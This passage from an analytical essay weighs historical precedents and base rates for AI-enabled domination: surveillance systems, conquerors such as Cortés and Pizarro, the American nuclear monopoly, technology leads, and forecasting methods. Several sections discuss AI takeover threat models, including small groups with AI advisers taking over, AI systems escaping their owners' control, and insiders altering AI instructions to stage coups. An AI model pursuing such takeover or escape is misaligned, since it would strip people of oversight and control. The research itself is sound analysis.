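| Flock Safety | United States | Reads licence plates | Police give vague reasons for searches, which makes audits ineffective |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects in public | Officers have wide discretion and no specific law limits them |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detects welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
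| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Recommends military targets | Analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking each one |
| IJOP | Xinjiang, China | Combines police, medical and other data | Simple rules decided whom to detain |
| Sfera | Moscow | Takes metro payments by facial recognition | By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people over protests |

Sania and colleagues conclude that features which help authoritarian practices, such as linked databases and weak oversight, appear in both democratic and authoritarian states. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that the systems do equal harm, because they looked for dangerous features and left what counteracts them to later research. Amsterdam's government, for example, dropped SlimmeCheck after audits found bias. Nobody in Moscow could do the same, because Russian law exempts the security services from its limits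 on biometric data.

The Moscow system officially began as a convenient way to pay for the metro, but the police later used it against protesters. When a democracy links its police, tax and medical records, every later government inherits the linked records. An elected leader who wanted to dismantle checks on his power would then not have to build a surveillance system first.

The Xinjiang system is also a reason not to put too much weight on how advanced the AI is. Its cameras and data collection were sophisticated, but the rules for selecting people for detention were crude. The Chinese government could detain people on a huge scale because it had the police, the camps and the will to use them.

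### What frightened people hide

Fear helps a dictator stay in power, but the more people fear him, the less they tell him and the less he can trust their praise. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998).

Suppose a share s of the population truly supports the ruler, and a share f of his opponents pretend to. His apparent support is then:

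s + f(1 − s)

If 95 per cent of opponents pretend to support a ruler whose real support is 60 per cent, he appears to have 98 per cent. If his real support falls to 40 per cent, he still appears to have 97 per cent, so he can hardly tell that he has lost his majority. Opponents can't tell either, which is why a few large protests can suddenly bring out many more people. The economist Timur Kuran used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

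Officials hide things from a ruler too, as Chinese officials hid poor harvests during the Great Leap Forward. Better technology can partly solve this. When China replaced manual reports of air pollution with automatic monitors, the reported level of one major pollutant immediately rose by 35 per cent, according to Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022). Local officials had apparently been under-reporting it, which was harder to do with automatic monitors.

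But officials may also control these technologies. In June 2022, bank customers in Henan province who could not withdraw their savings tried to travel to Zhengzhou to protest. Officials there turned more than 1,300 people's Covid health codes red, which restricted their movement. The central government had intended the codes for tracking the disease, but local officials used them to stop an embarrassing protest. The story came out and several officials were punished, mainly because the customers complained online.

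A dictator may also ignore accurate information. The Stasi sent East Germany's leaders reports of growing discontent. Erich Honecker, who led the country until October 1989, later said he had paid the reports little attention because they resembled what he could read in the Western press.

Opinions are harder for machines to measure than pollution, because people can change what they say and do when they know they are being watched. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang used data on Chinese censorship to test how this affects AI. He trained AI systems to spot sensitive posts and found that they were less accurate when there had been more censorship and repression, because frightened people had written fewer such posts for the systems to learn from. The systems were least accurate in a crisis, when people began to say what they really thought.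 Adding more data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem.

Data from freer countries helped with censorship, because people there write openly about subjects that Chinese users avoid. Today's dictatorships can therefore improve their censorship by learning from societies they do not control, but a regime that ruled the whole world would have no such societies to learn from.

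## How often has a technological lead let one power dominate others?

No regime has ruled the whole world. According to 80,000 Hours, the Mongols at their height ruled about 20 per cent of the world's land and 30 per cent of its people, and the British Empire ruled about 25 per cent of each. About a third of all people lived under communist regimes in the mid-1980s, but those regimes never acted as one power. China and the Soviet Union fought over their border in 1969, and China invaded Vietnam in 1979.

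These empires owed only part of their size to technology. The Mongols relied mostly on their cavalry and took siege engineers from the peoples they conquered. Britain led the world in industry for much of the nineteenth century, but its empire was largest around 1920, decades after American industry had overtaken Britain's.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead big enough to let one power dominate all others a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, quotes his 2014 definition, which requires advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whoever holds the advantage may choose not to use it. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as decisive depends on the period, since weapons that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough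 today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since Russia and the United States can each destroy most of the other's cities but cannot dictate how the other is governed.

No power has ever dominated the world, but the record is short. Ships have connected the Americas with the rest of the world for only about 500 years. The rule of thumb used earlier for coups (3 divided by the number of years observed) puts the upper end of the plausible rate at 0.6 per cent a year, or about a 45 per cent chance over a century. The true rate is surely much lower, but we can't learn that by counting past cases. We can learn more about how a lead turns into control from smaller conquests.

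### Conquerors with a few hundred men

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the capital, Cuzco, the following year. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues from these cases that a small force with a modest edge can sometimes conquer a huge society, so an AI system might not need godlike technology to take over the world. His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

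| Commander | European soldiers | Opponents | Local allies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cortés | About 500 on landing, 1,000 at the final assault | 80,000–300,000 warriors at the final assault | 80,000–200,000 warriors |
| Pizarro | 168 at first | An empire larger than the Aztecs' | Some of the Inca generals |
| Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 | Wealthy port cities, some with more cannon than he had | Rivals of the local rulers |

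Cortés and Pizarro used similar methods. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage in his own palace and gave orders through him. Pizarro arranged a supposedly peaceful meeting with the Inca emperor Atahualpa, ambushed him, took him hostage and gave orders through him too. Both men then recruited local people who had their own reasons to fight the empire.

Kokotajlo doesn't think weapons alone explain the Spanish conquest of Mexico. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered it if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then left. He suggests that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice at conquest. Spain had already taken the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for about a century.

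Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that disease was a large part of why the Spanish won. Smallpox or another European disease probably killed the previous Inca emperor and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths started the civil war that Atahualpa had just won. In Mexico, Cortés held Moctezuma captive before smallpox reached Tenochtitlan, but he lost his only all-out fight with the city before the epidemic. The Aztecs drove him out in the summer of 1520 and killed more than half his men. Smallpox struck that autumn and killed the new emperor, and Cortés captured the city the next year.

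Kokotajlo at first accepted part of the criticism and limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption. After reading three long histories, he withdrew that concession and said his original claims were correct. He had based the post on Wikipedia articles, so the later reading makes it more credible, but he did not explain in the post what in the histories had persuaded him.

Local allies are a bigger problem for the claim that 500 men conquered an empire. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of the army that took Tenochtitlan. Most of the rest came from Tlaxcala and other cities that wanted to be rid of the Aztecs. The Spanish later ruled their allies too, helped by a steady flow of settlers and by epidemics that kept killing local people for decades.

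The case is still relevant to AI. Kokotajlo suggests we imagine humans with AI advisers defeating humans without them until the advisers are in charge, rather than robots fighting humans. The conquests are good evidence that a small outside group can exploit other people's wars, but much weaker evidence that it can win with only a modest technological edge. The Aztecs and Incas had neither steel weapons nor cavalry, both of which had been common in Europe and Asia for well over a thousand years.

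Albuquerque had a much smaller edge and conquered much less, taking ports rather than empires. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but his attack on Aden failed that year, and Portugal never closed the Red Sea to its rivals. Other expeditions did far worse, so the three famous ones make success look more likely than it usually was. Hernando de Soto landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men. About half of them died, and the expedition conquered nothing.

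The closest precedent for an AI company may be the East India Company. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 of its troops against the ruler of Bengal's army of roughly 50,000. Clive had secretly promised the throne to one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept his men out of the fighting. Within eight years the Company was collecting Bengal's taxes. A private firm can therefore take over a rich state. But Parliament tightened its control over the Company from 1773, and the British government took the Company's territory in 1858.

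### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. No other state has come as close to sole possession of a decisive weapon. But for most of that time the United States had very few bombs. The Department of Energy (1993) gives the official figures, and Gartner gives higher ones in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

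| Year | Bombs (Energy Department) | Bombs (Gartner) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

Even the lower figures overstate what the United States could have done at short notice. In early 1947 it had no fully assembled bombs, and a trained crew needed about two days to put one together. Few people knew this. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon complained that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred.

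Some people wanted to use the American monopoly on atomic weapons before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, argued in 1946 that the United States, if it were truly realistic, would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to build atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leading campaigner for disarmament, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Calls for preventive war continued after the monopoly ended. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly proposed starting a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his speech.

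The government tried to settle the matter by agreement instead. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* says the plan collapsed because Stalin realised that the American side could easily outvote him. He also had little reason to stop his own bomb project while the Americans kept their weapons and knowledge. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first, and the talks failed.

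Its nuclear monopoly gave the United States surprisingly little control over Soviet behaviour. In June 1948, Stalin cut the roads and railways to West Berlin, although he had no atomic bombs and the Americans had about fifty. President Harry Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic weapons. He broke the blockade by supplying the city from the air for almost a year. The American bomb did not stop Stalin from starting the blockade, though it may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes.

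### Why the United States held back

Some people cite the US nuclear monopoly as evidence that a country with a decisive lead would not abuse it. Whether it supports that conclusion depends on why the United States held back, and there are several explanations.

The United States may have held back from attacking the Soviet Union because it had too few bombs to win. In May 1949, a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning much of western Europe. If so, the case offers no reassurance about AI, because a country with an AI lead large enough to win with few losses would not have this reason for restraint.

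**Public opinion.** Americans wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. An unprovoked war would have meant sending many of them back. A leader with automated weapons would have less to fear from soldiers' objections. Voters also can't restrain the use of a lead they don't know about, which was part of McMahon's complaint.

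**Institutions.** McMahon was the main author of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put nuclear weapons under civilian control. In July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Truman refused the armed forces' request for custody of the bombs. If such checks were decisive, who leads in AI matters a great deal, because a democratic government might hold back where a dictator or an unsupervised company would not.

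Moral values may explain why the United States did not use its early nuclear lead to attack its rivals. Truman told his advisers in 1948 that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. A major government strategy paper in 1950 also rejected preventive war, partly because most Americans would find it repugnant. If so, whether a power with a lead in AI would show similar restraint depends on the character of the people in charge, or on the goals of an AI system that acts for itself.

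A shortage of bombs may well explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the first few years after 1945. But by 1952 the United States had 841 bombs to the Soviet Union's perhaps fifty, and it still did not attack. Something else must have mattered by then, possibly the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate against America's allies. Truman's values did not rule out using the bomb in a war already under way, since he had allowed two atomic attacks on Japanese cities in 1945.

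The monopoly probably never gave its holder a decisive strategic advantage. The case shows that a government may decline a war it would struggle to win, but we know of no government that could have taken over the world safely.

Dialogue Review reports that Bostrom also thinks people hold back partly because they dislike staking everything on one gamble. For a government that already rules a continent, gaining a second would matter less than losing the first. An AI system that valued every extra unit of resources equally would stake everything it had on any slightly better than even chance of doubling it. We can't infer from the history of the Cold War whether AI systems will have goals like that, because that depends on how developers train them.

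### Britain's telegraph cables

A technological lead can also give a country leverage without conquest. Around 1900, British companies owned more than half of the world's undersea telegraph cables. Competitors needed specialised ships, places to bring cables ashore, and gutta-percha, a natural latex from South-East Asia that kept seawater out. Britain's industry and empire made all of these easier to get. Other countries used the British network because it already went almost everywhere.

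Just after Britain declared war on Germany in August 1914, a British ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. Germany then had to send most of its overseas messages by radio or over routes that Britain could monitor. In January 1917, the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, secretly offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. British codebreakers intercepted the message, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

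Britain's advantage in telegraph cables faded as other countries found alternatives. Rival states had seen the danger of depending on British cables and laid more of their own. In the 1920s, short-wave radio began to carry messages between continents far more cheaply than cables could. The British cable companies lost so much business that they had to merge with their main radio competitor in 1929.

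A country that leads in AI could get similar leverage by deciding who may buy advanced chips or use its best models. If the telegraph is a good guide, that leverage could be very effective in an emergency, but using it would give every other customer a reason to look for another supplier. They might need a long time to find one, given that Britain dominated the cable business for about fifty years.

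### How leads end

Some leads have lasted much longer than others, and they have ended in different ways.

| Lead | Approximate length | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Portuguese control of key Indian Ocean ports | A century | Rivals joined forces, as when English ships helped Persia take Hormuz in 1622 |
| British water-powered cotton spinning, over the United States | 20 years | Samuel Slater emigrated in 1789, despite a ban, and rebuilt the machines from memory |
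| British undersea cables | 50 years | Competitors laid cables and adopted radio |
| British all-big-gun battleships, over Germany | 3 years | Germany built its own |
| American atomic bomb | 4 years | The Soviet Union combined espionage with a huge programme of its own |
| American hydrogen bomb | 3 years | Soviet physicists developed their own |

Spies shortened the American nuclear monopoly, probably by only a year or two. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave the Soviet Union detailed plans, but it still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Secrecy therefore delays competitors most when the secret is the main thing they lack. Stolen AI software might be easier to use than stolen bomb designs, because a thief with enough chips could run a copied model almost at once.

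The leading projects in Bostrom's historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of the next, according to *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's summary of his chapter on the subject. The AI researcher Paul Christiano contributed a section to the summary explaining why such leads rarely make one group dominant. A small group usually does research more slowly than everyone else combined, and it can earn more by selling a technology widely than by hoarding it. In wartime, countries that fall behind can also share what they know with their allies. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

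The leading AI companies now have far larger budgets. A company that spends $100 billion a year would have to grow about 1,000-fold to match a world economy of $100 trillion. But Cortés and Clive never outproduced the societies they defeated. Christiano's argument is convincing about economic competition, but less so about a group that can take control of other people's armies and governments.

### Could an AI lead grow?

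Past leads mostly shrank because followers learned from leaders faster than leaders could pull away. AI might be different if the best system could do much of the research needed to build its successor. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that automated research and robot factories could raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year and give the leader decisive military superiority. If growth that fast is plausible, so is a large economic lead. After about ten years, a country growing at 30 per cent a year would be ten times richer than a rival that started equal and grew at 3 per cent.

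Sytsma's model helps explain when a lead grows and when it fades. In the simplest case, a lead that starts at size g₀ has this size after t years:

g(t) = g₀ × e^(λt)

If rivals copy quickly enough that λ is −0.25, the lead halves about every 2.8 years. If better AI speeds up AI research enough that λ is 0.1, the lead doubles about every seven years.

A lead can also grow without AI that improves itself. Better AI gets wider use, and wider use provides data and experience that make the AI better. Let x be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, and z its advantage in how widely it uses AI. Leaving out hardware and any initial head start, they change each year as follows:

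change in x = βz − ax

change in z = ρx − bz

Here a and b measure how fast rivals catch up, while β and ρ measure how strongly each advantage increases the other. Both advantages eventually disappear if βρ is less than ab, and both grow if βρ is greater. If a and b are both 0.2, for example, ab is 0.04. The lead then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, which makes βρ 0.01, but if both are 0.9, βρ is 0.81 and the lead grows quickly, at least until the leader runs short of hardware.

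Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of the full model with different assumptions. The leader and follower converged in only about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. About 96 per cent of these extreme outcomes involved AI that sped up its own improvement. In runs with such AI, once the leader was five times richer than the follower, even strong efforts to deny the leader technology and hardware prevented the extreme outcome only 12 per cent of the time.

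Those shares depend on the range Sytsma assumed for λ, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about 62 per cent of simulations. The top of the range depends on guesses about how much faster AI research would become and how much of the gain rivals would fail to copy. The model also leaves out alliances, which helped end Portugal's lead in the Indian Ocean. It is more useful for working out what to measure than for estimating how likely domination is.

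AI rivals have so far stayed fairly close to each other. A summary of RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to match leading American models in January 2025 despite export controls on chips. Later that year, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. The gap was still a matter of months in 2026.

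The value of a technological lead depends on how fast the technology is advancing, so a lead of a few months could matter even though it is much shorter than the four-year nuclear monopoly. Suppose a thirty-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial age. Germany's army of 1939, for example, could probably have beaten any army of 1910. If AI made technology advance 100 times faster, a lead of less than four months would be worth as much. Weapons and factories are improving far more slowly than that today. If they ever did improve that fast, followers with nearly equal AI would speed up too, so the lead might shrink to days.

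The gap between published models also doesn't account for systems that companies keep to themselves. Companies currently have good reason to release their best models, because customers pay for them. If a company could gain more by using its best system in secret, the gap between published models might stay at a few months while the real lead grew.

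## When can a historical rate be applied to advanced AI?

No power has ever dominated the world, so we can estimate a base rate for world domination only from how long it has failed to happen. The usual tool is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of the event. It starts from a uniform prior, meaning that before looking at the record we treat every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n years without the event, the chance of getting through the next year without it is (n + 1) / (n + 2). When we multiply these chances over m years, nearly everything cancels:

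(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance that somebody does dominate the world within m years is 1 minus this. Here is that chance for the next century, with four starting dates.

| Start of the count | Years without domination by 2026 | Chance in the next century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early states, about 5,000 years ago | 5,000 | 2% |
| Regular Atlantic crossings, about 1500 | 526 | 16% |
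| First atomic bombs, 1945 | 81 | 55% |
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 95% |

Every row uses the same fact, that it has never happened. The rule doesn't determine which row to use, because we have to choose n ourselves. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post by Tom Davidson, recommends starting the count when the event first became much more likely. That is sensible, but it requires a theory of what makes domination possible. If ocean-going ships made it possible, the count starts around 1500, and if nuclear weapons did, it starts in 1945. If it takes advanced AI, the count has hardly begun, and the rule's estimate isn't credible.

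Davidson (2021) met this problem when he used the rule to forecast AI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He identified the rule's main fault as the 50 per cent chance it gives the event in the first year, when n is 0. Someone using it in 1950, just after a second country acquired nuclear weapons, would have put the chance of nuclear war that year at one in two. Davidson's remedy is to add a number M to the count, which makes the yearly chance 1 / (n + M + 2), and to choose M so that the first year's chance is reasonable.

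Suppose the first year's chance of world domination was 1 in 1,000, an invented figure. M is then 998, and the chance over the next century is 1.6 per cent if we count from 5,000 years ago and 8.5 per cent if we count from 1945. The starting date now changes the answer about fivefold, down from 28-fold. But a real estimate would need a basis for the first year's chance. For nuclear war, Davidson suggests looking at how often the two most powerful countries have fought all-out wars, which means choosing another reference class.

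When no starting date stands out, he recommends averaging over several. Under the plain rule, starting dates of 5,000 years ago, 1500 and 1945 give an average of 24 per cent. He also suggests we can give more weight to the dates whose rules fit the evidence better. Here that raises the average to about 49 per cent, because the predictions of a rule that starts in 1945 have had fewer years in which to fail. I doubt many people would double their estimate of the risk of world domination for this reason.

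The unit used to calculate the rate also matters. When Davidson counted researchers' work or computing power instead of calendar years, his estimates rose by a factor of two to four, because both were growing fast. His forecasts are now old, but the same choice of unit arises for any rate that depends on technology.

### Striking cases

A list of memorable cases can mislead much as a badly chosen date can. The economist James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) describes thirteen ways AI far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, and gives several precedents for each. The precedents for takeover alone include the colonisation of Australia, Cortés, the Normans, the Bolsheviks, the Manchu conquest of China and the East India Company, and in nearly all of these the better organised side won.

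Similar cases with the opposite outcome are easy to find. Miller includes the European division of Africa, but Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and stayed independent for another forty years. He includes the Bolshevik seizure of Petrograd, but communist risings failed in Berlin in 1919, Hamburg in 1923 and Tallinn in 1924. He also includes Sam Altman, who returned as head of OpenAI within five days of the board dismissing him in 2023. But Steve Jobs lost his fight with Apple's board in 1985, and Uber's investors forced out Travis Kalanick in 2017.

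In the comments on *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, Miller agreed that the article would have been stronger if it had included successful defences. He said his aim was to show that worries about AI follow patterns that have already done harm. A few real cases are enough for that, but they can't give a rate, because a list of twenty successful conquests would look the same whether there had been 25 attempts or 2,000.

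Optimists select cases as well. Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You* (2024) uses the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the early internet to argue that democracies can steer a new technology. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, calls these curious choices, partly because private interests now drive space exploration and the open internet has helped to spread surveillance. It suggests the limits on weapons of mass destruction as a better example of control. That example might make Harding's argument more persuasive, but it would not make her sample fairer, since it was also picked because control mostly worked.

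The remedy is to set the rule for including cases before looking at how they ended. Powell and Thyne did this with coups, and Jones and Olken did it with leaders' deaths. For small expeditions against large states, it would mean listing every one that set out in a given period, including obscure ones. Nobody seems to have done this for the kinds of cases that writers on AI cite most.

### Cases that share a cause

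Even a complete list of cases can contain less evidence than its length suggests. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union installed or helped to install communist governments in Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria. All six lost their monopoly on power within about a year in 1989 and 1990, after Gorbachev made clear that he would not send troops to save them. Their collapses depended largely on that one decision, so they provide much less evidence about how long dictatorships last than six independent cases would.

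Statisticians have a rough way to allow for this. If ρ is the correlation between the fates of any two regimes, then n regimes carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the outcomes of six Soviet-installed regimes had a correlation of 0.8, an invented figure, the six would count as 1.2 independent cases. The true correlation was high but not perfect, since the Soviet Union also installed North Korea's government, which is still in power.

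AI could link regimes in the same way. Several rulers who bought their security systems from one foreign supplier might all fall, or all survive, because of what the supplier did. A historical rate based on regimes that survived or fell independently would then understate the chance of many regimes falling at once.

### Very few extreme cases

Totalitarian regimes are the cases that matter most for AI, but they are also the rarest. The five considered earlier had ruled for a combined 245 years by 2026, with three endings, which gives a yearly chance of ending of about 1.2 per cent. With so few endings, the underlying rate could differ considerably from this estimate, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 3.6 per cent a year. A new regime's chance of lasting a century would be 78 per cent at the lowest of these rates and 3 per cent at the highest.

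That range assumes that the five regimes are independent, that we chose them fairly and that we agree on when each one ended. Dropping any of these assumptions widens the range. More research on these regimes would help us understand them but wouldn't increase the sample size.

### Do analogies help people forecast?

Many people reason from history without counting cases. They think of a past event that resembles the present one and expect a similar result. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) tested whether a more careful version of this method works.

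Green and Armstrong sent experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised any past conflicts they thought the experts might recognise. One group of experts chose the outcome they expected from a list. The other group described as many similar past cases as they could, noted the similarities and differences, and rated how close each case was from 0 to 10. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of each expert's closest case as the forecast.

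| Forecasts | Share correct |
| --- | --- |
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts who had any | 46% |
| Experts with only one analogy | 38% |
| Experts with two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Following the analogies mechanically worked better than letting the experts interpret them. In the 22 cases where experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies, they were right 25 per cent of the time. They would have been right 45 per cent of the time if they had followed the analogies. Long experience in managing conflicts did not make the experts' forecasts more accurate.

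These results are encouraging, but the 60 per cent figure comes from only 23 forecasts, and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. On the takeover bid, only 8 per cent of the structured forecasts were right, far worse than guessing. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) later tested the method and found that it improved accuracy by an average of 8.4 per cent over unaided judgement.

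Expecting anything like 60 per cent for AI would be a mistake. Pay disputes and takeover bids happen every year, so experts can remember several and may have taken part in one, but nobody has direct experience of an AI-enabled seizure of power. Finding several cases before drawing a conclusion probably still helps.

Green and Armstrong give an example of relying on a single comparable case. When American officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, they relied on the British port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe, and ten years later the tanker Sea Empress ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. The few years of the American nuclear monopoly are a similarly short record for judging how a government with a large lead in AI would behave.

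In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used interviews and declassified documents to argue that comparisons with Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu shaped American decisions on Vietnam, and did not merely justify decisions already made. In *Beware of Munich* (2021), he quotes a note that President Lyndon Johnson wrote to himself: "To give in = another Munich." At Munich in 1938, Britain had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told Johnson that Vietnam was a different case, but did not persuade him.

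Khong thinks analogies tend to mislead leaders by drawing attention to similarities and hiding differences. The lesson of Munich also depends on a guess that Hitler would have backed down if Britain had stood firm. Arguments from the nuclear monopoly similarly depend on a guess about what the United States would have done if it had had enough bombs to win easily.

But Vietnam is a striking case, and analogies have sometimes helped. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy opposed a surprise air strike on Cuba because it reminded him of Pearl Harbor, and President Kennedy chose a blockade. Researchers pay less attention to the reasoning behind decisions that went well, so we don't know how often analogies mislead.

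### Looking for a structural break

One way to find important differences that an analogy might hide is to identify the cause behind a historical rate and ask whether AI removes, weakens or strengthens it. If AI doesn't change the cause, the historical rate is still a reasonable guide.

Insiders removed the dictator in 68 per cent of the non-constitutional exits in Svolik's count. If a ruler's yearly chance of losing power non-constitutionally were 5 per cent, an invented figure, removal by insiders would account for about 3.4 percentage points of it.

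| Effect of AI on removal by insiders | Yearly chance of losing power | Chance of avoiding this for 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 5% | 21% |
| Half as likely | 3.3% | 36% |
| Impossible | 1.6% | 61% |
| Half as likely again | 6.7% | 13% |

The choice between the rows depends on what insiders need to succeed. They need to find one another without the ruler learning of it, and they need armed men who will obey them or at least stay out of the way. AI surveillance would weaken the cause by making plotting more dangerous, and AI soldiers loyal to the ruler would weaken it by leaving the plotters with fewer armed people they could win over.

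But anyone who can change the AI systems' instructions is an insider too, and might do alone what once took several battalions. For such people, AI strengthens the cause of coups. Whether AI makes coups more or less likely overall therefore depends on how many people have this access and whether any of them can use it without the others' approval. Both depend on how a government sets up its systems, and outsiders could sometimes learn them years before anyone attempted a coup.

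Even if removal by insiders became impossible, the other causes would remain. At 1.6 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding forced removal for a thousand years is about one in twelve million. Anyone who expects AI to make a regime last that long has to apply the same test to uprisings, foreign intervention and everything else that has ended dictatorships. The remaining rates could also rise, because officers who can't stage a coup might support an uprising instead.

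The test is hardest to use when historians disagree about the cause. For example, democracy may have spread because rulers needed workers, a cause AI could remove entirely, or because people came to believe they had a right to vote, which AI might hardly affect. Until historians settle the question, we have to allow for both possibilities.

### What past cases lack

Some features of advanced AI have no full historical counterpart. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AI while accepting that such AI is in a real sense unprecedented. This approach is reasonable, but it helps to specify what is new.

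Companies hold much of the power over AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that by 2022, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford's AI index tracked. It compares today's technology giants with the East India Company, which is at least a partial precedent for company power. But the East India Company had its own army, which the technology companies lack, and their cultural and political influence may be wider than the Company's ever was. Given these differences, this single case is a poor basis for estimating what several technology companies will do.

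AI systems may also fail to obey their owners. Rulers have lost control of armed servants: Egypt's slave soldiers, the Mamluks, killed their sultan in 1250 and founded a regime that lasted until 1517. But the Mamluks were people with recognisable wants, so a ruler could try to bribe or frighten them. An AI system's aims would come from its training, and its owner might not know what they were. Datasets on coups contain no case in which something other than a person took charge.

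In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe this problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to monitor, limit and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They acknowledge that neither capability nor control has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety. The idea helps organise questions about control, but nobody can yet derive a yearly rate from it.

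The last new feature is speed. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster, so that the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy wrote that if the US government had had to decide within 24 hours during that crisis, he thought it would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

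If everything sped up equally, they point out, history would follow the same path in less time. The danger is that people and institutions would not keep up. If technology advanced ten times faster, a four-year term of government would span forty years' worth of new technology.

This makes it important to know what a historical rate depends on. Suppose one kind of seizure of power has had a 0.2 per cent chance of happening each year because new technologies keep creating openings for it. The chance is about 2 per cent over an ordinary decade, but about 18 per cent over a decade with a century's worth of new technology. A rate that depends on the human body, such as the rate at which dictators die of old age, would not change in this way unless medicine changed too, because a dictator who is 70 at the start of the decade is only 80 at the end.

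### A break with the past or a normal technology?

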